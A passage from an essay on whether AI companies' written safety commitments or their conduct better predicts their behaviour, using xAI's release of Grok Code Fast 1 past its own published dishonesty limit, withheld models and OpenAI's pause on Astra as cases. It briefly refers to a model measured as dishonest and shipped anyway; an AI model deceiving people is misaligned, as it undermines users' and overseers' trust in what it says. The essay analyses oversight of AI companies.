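The press can also miss a breach. xAI had published both its limit and its score, but the press didn't report the violation until about a month later, when Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* covered it after AI Lab Watch had pointed it out. A breach that required inside knowledge to detect would be much easier to overlook.

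xAI's framework had a second numerical limit that received far less attention. A model was supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not say whether Grok Code Fast 1 met this limit. It may well have done, since the model refused almost all harmful requests in a broader test, according to xAI's model card. But a possible pass that the company did not report cannot offset a clear failure in anyone's count.

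Withheld models are even harder to count. GovAI could identify models missing from Europe because they had appeared in the United States, but if a company abandons a model everywhere, there is no other market to check. A company that quietly cancels dangerous models may therefore look the same as one that never has any to cancel, so a lack of announced cancellations is weak evidence that a company would release any model, however dangerous.

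The likelihood-ratio example also treats promises and conduct as separate pieces of evidence, though a promise can change what a company does. Written rules probably prompted some of Anthropic's protections against misuse and some of OpenAI's caution over Astra. If so, removing the rules could make the companies less careful, but an observer who saw only their caution might conclude that they were careful by nature and did not need written rules.

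### Whether conduct always outranks words

Someone sceptical of AI companies might reply that studying their documents is unnecessary, and that readers should go by conduct whenever it conflicts with a company's statements. On this view, a sensible reader should ignore the statements because companies gain customers, employees and political goodwill by sounding careful, whether or not they are. The sceptic might add that people can be hurt by what a company releases but not by what it writes about the release.

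A sceptic who trusts conduct over statements is mostly right about predicting releases. xAI's decision to ship a model at 71.9 per cent is better evidence than the limit it had published of how it would treat another failed test in similar circumstances. But statements still have some predictive value. They can become more informative when false ones are penalised, and a company that expects to deal with the same regulators for years has a reason to protect its credibility.

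The sceptic's rule of ignoring statements cannot establish whether a company kept its word, because that depends on what the company promised as well as what it did. If xAI had never published a limit, Grok Code Fast 1 would have been just as dishonest, but xAI would not have breached a commitment. The rule would also treat a company that broke a promise to pause the same as one that had never promised anything.

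Conduct does not reveal motives either. An observer who sees a company delay a model may be as wrong about the reason as Harris was about the children with one shoe. The people who made the decision may be the only ones who can correct the mistake. They may also lie, which is a reason to compare their answers with internal records.

The sceptic would also lose much of the evidence about conduct, since what outsiders know about the pause on Astra comes mainly from OpenAI. The sceptic can doubt the company's account and ask for the logs, but without that account would have almost no record of what stopped and what continued.
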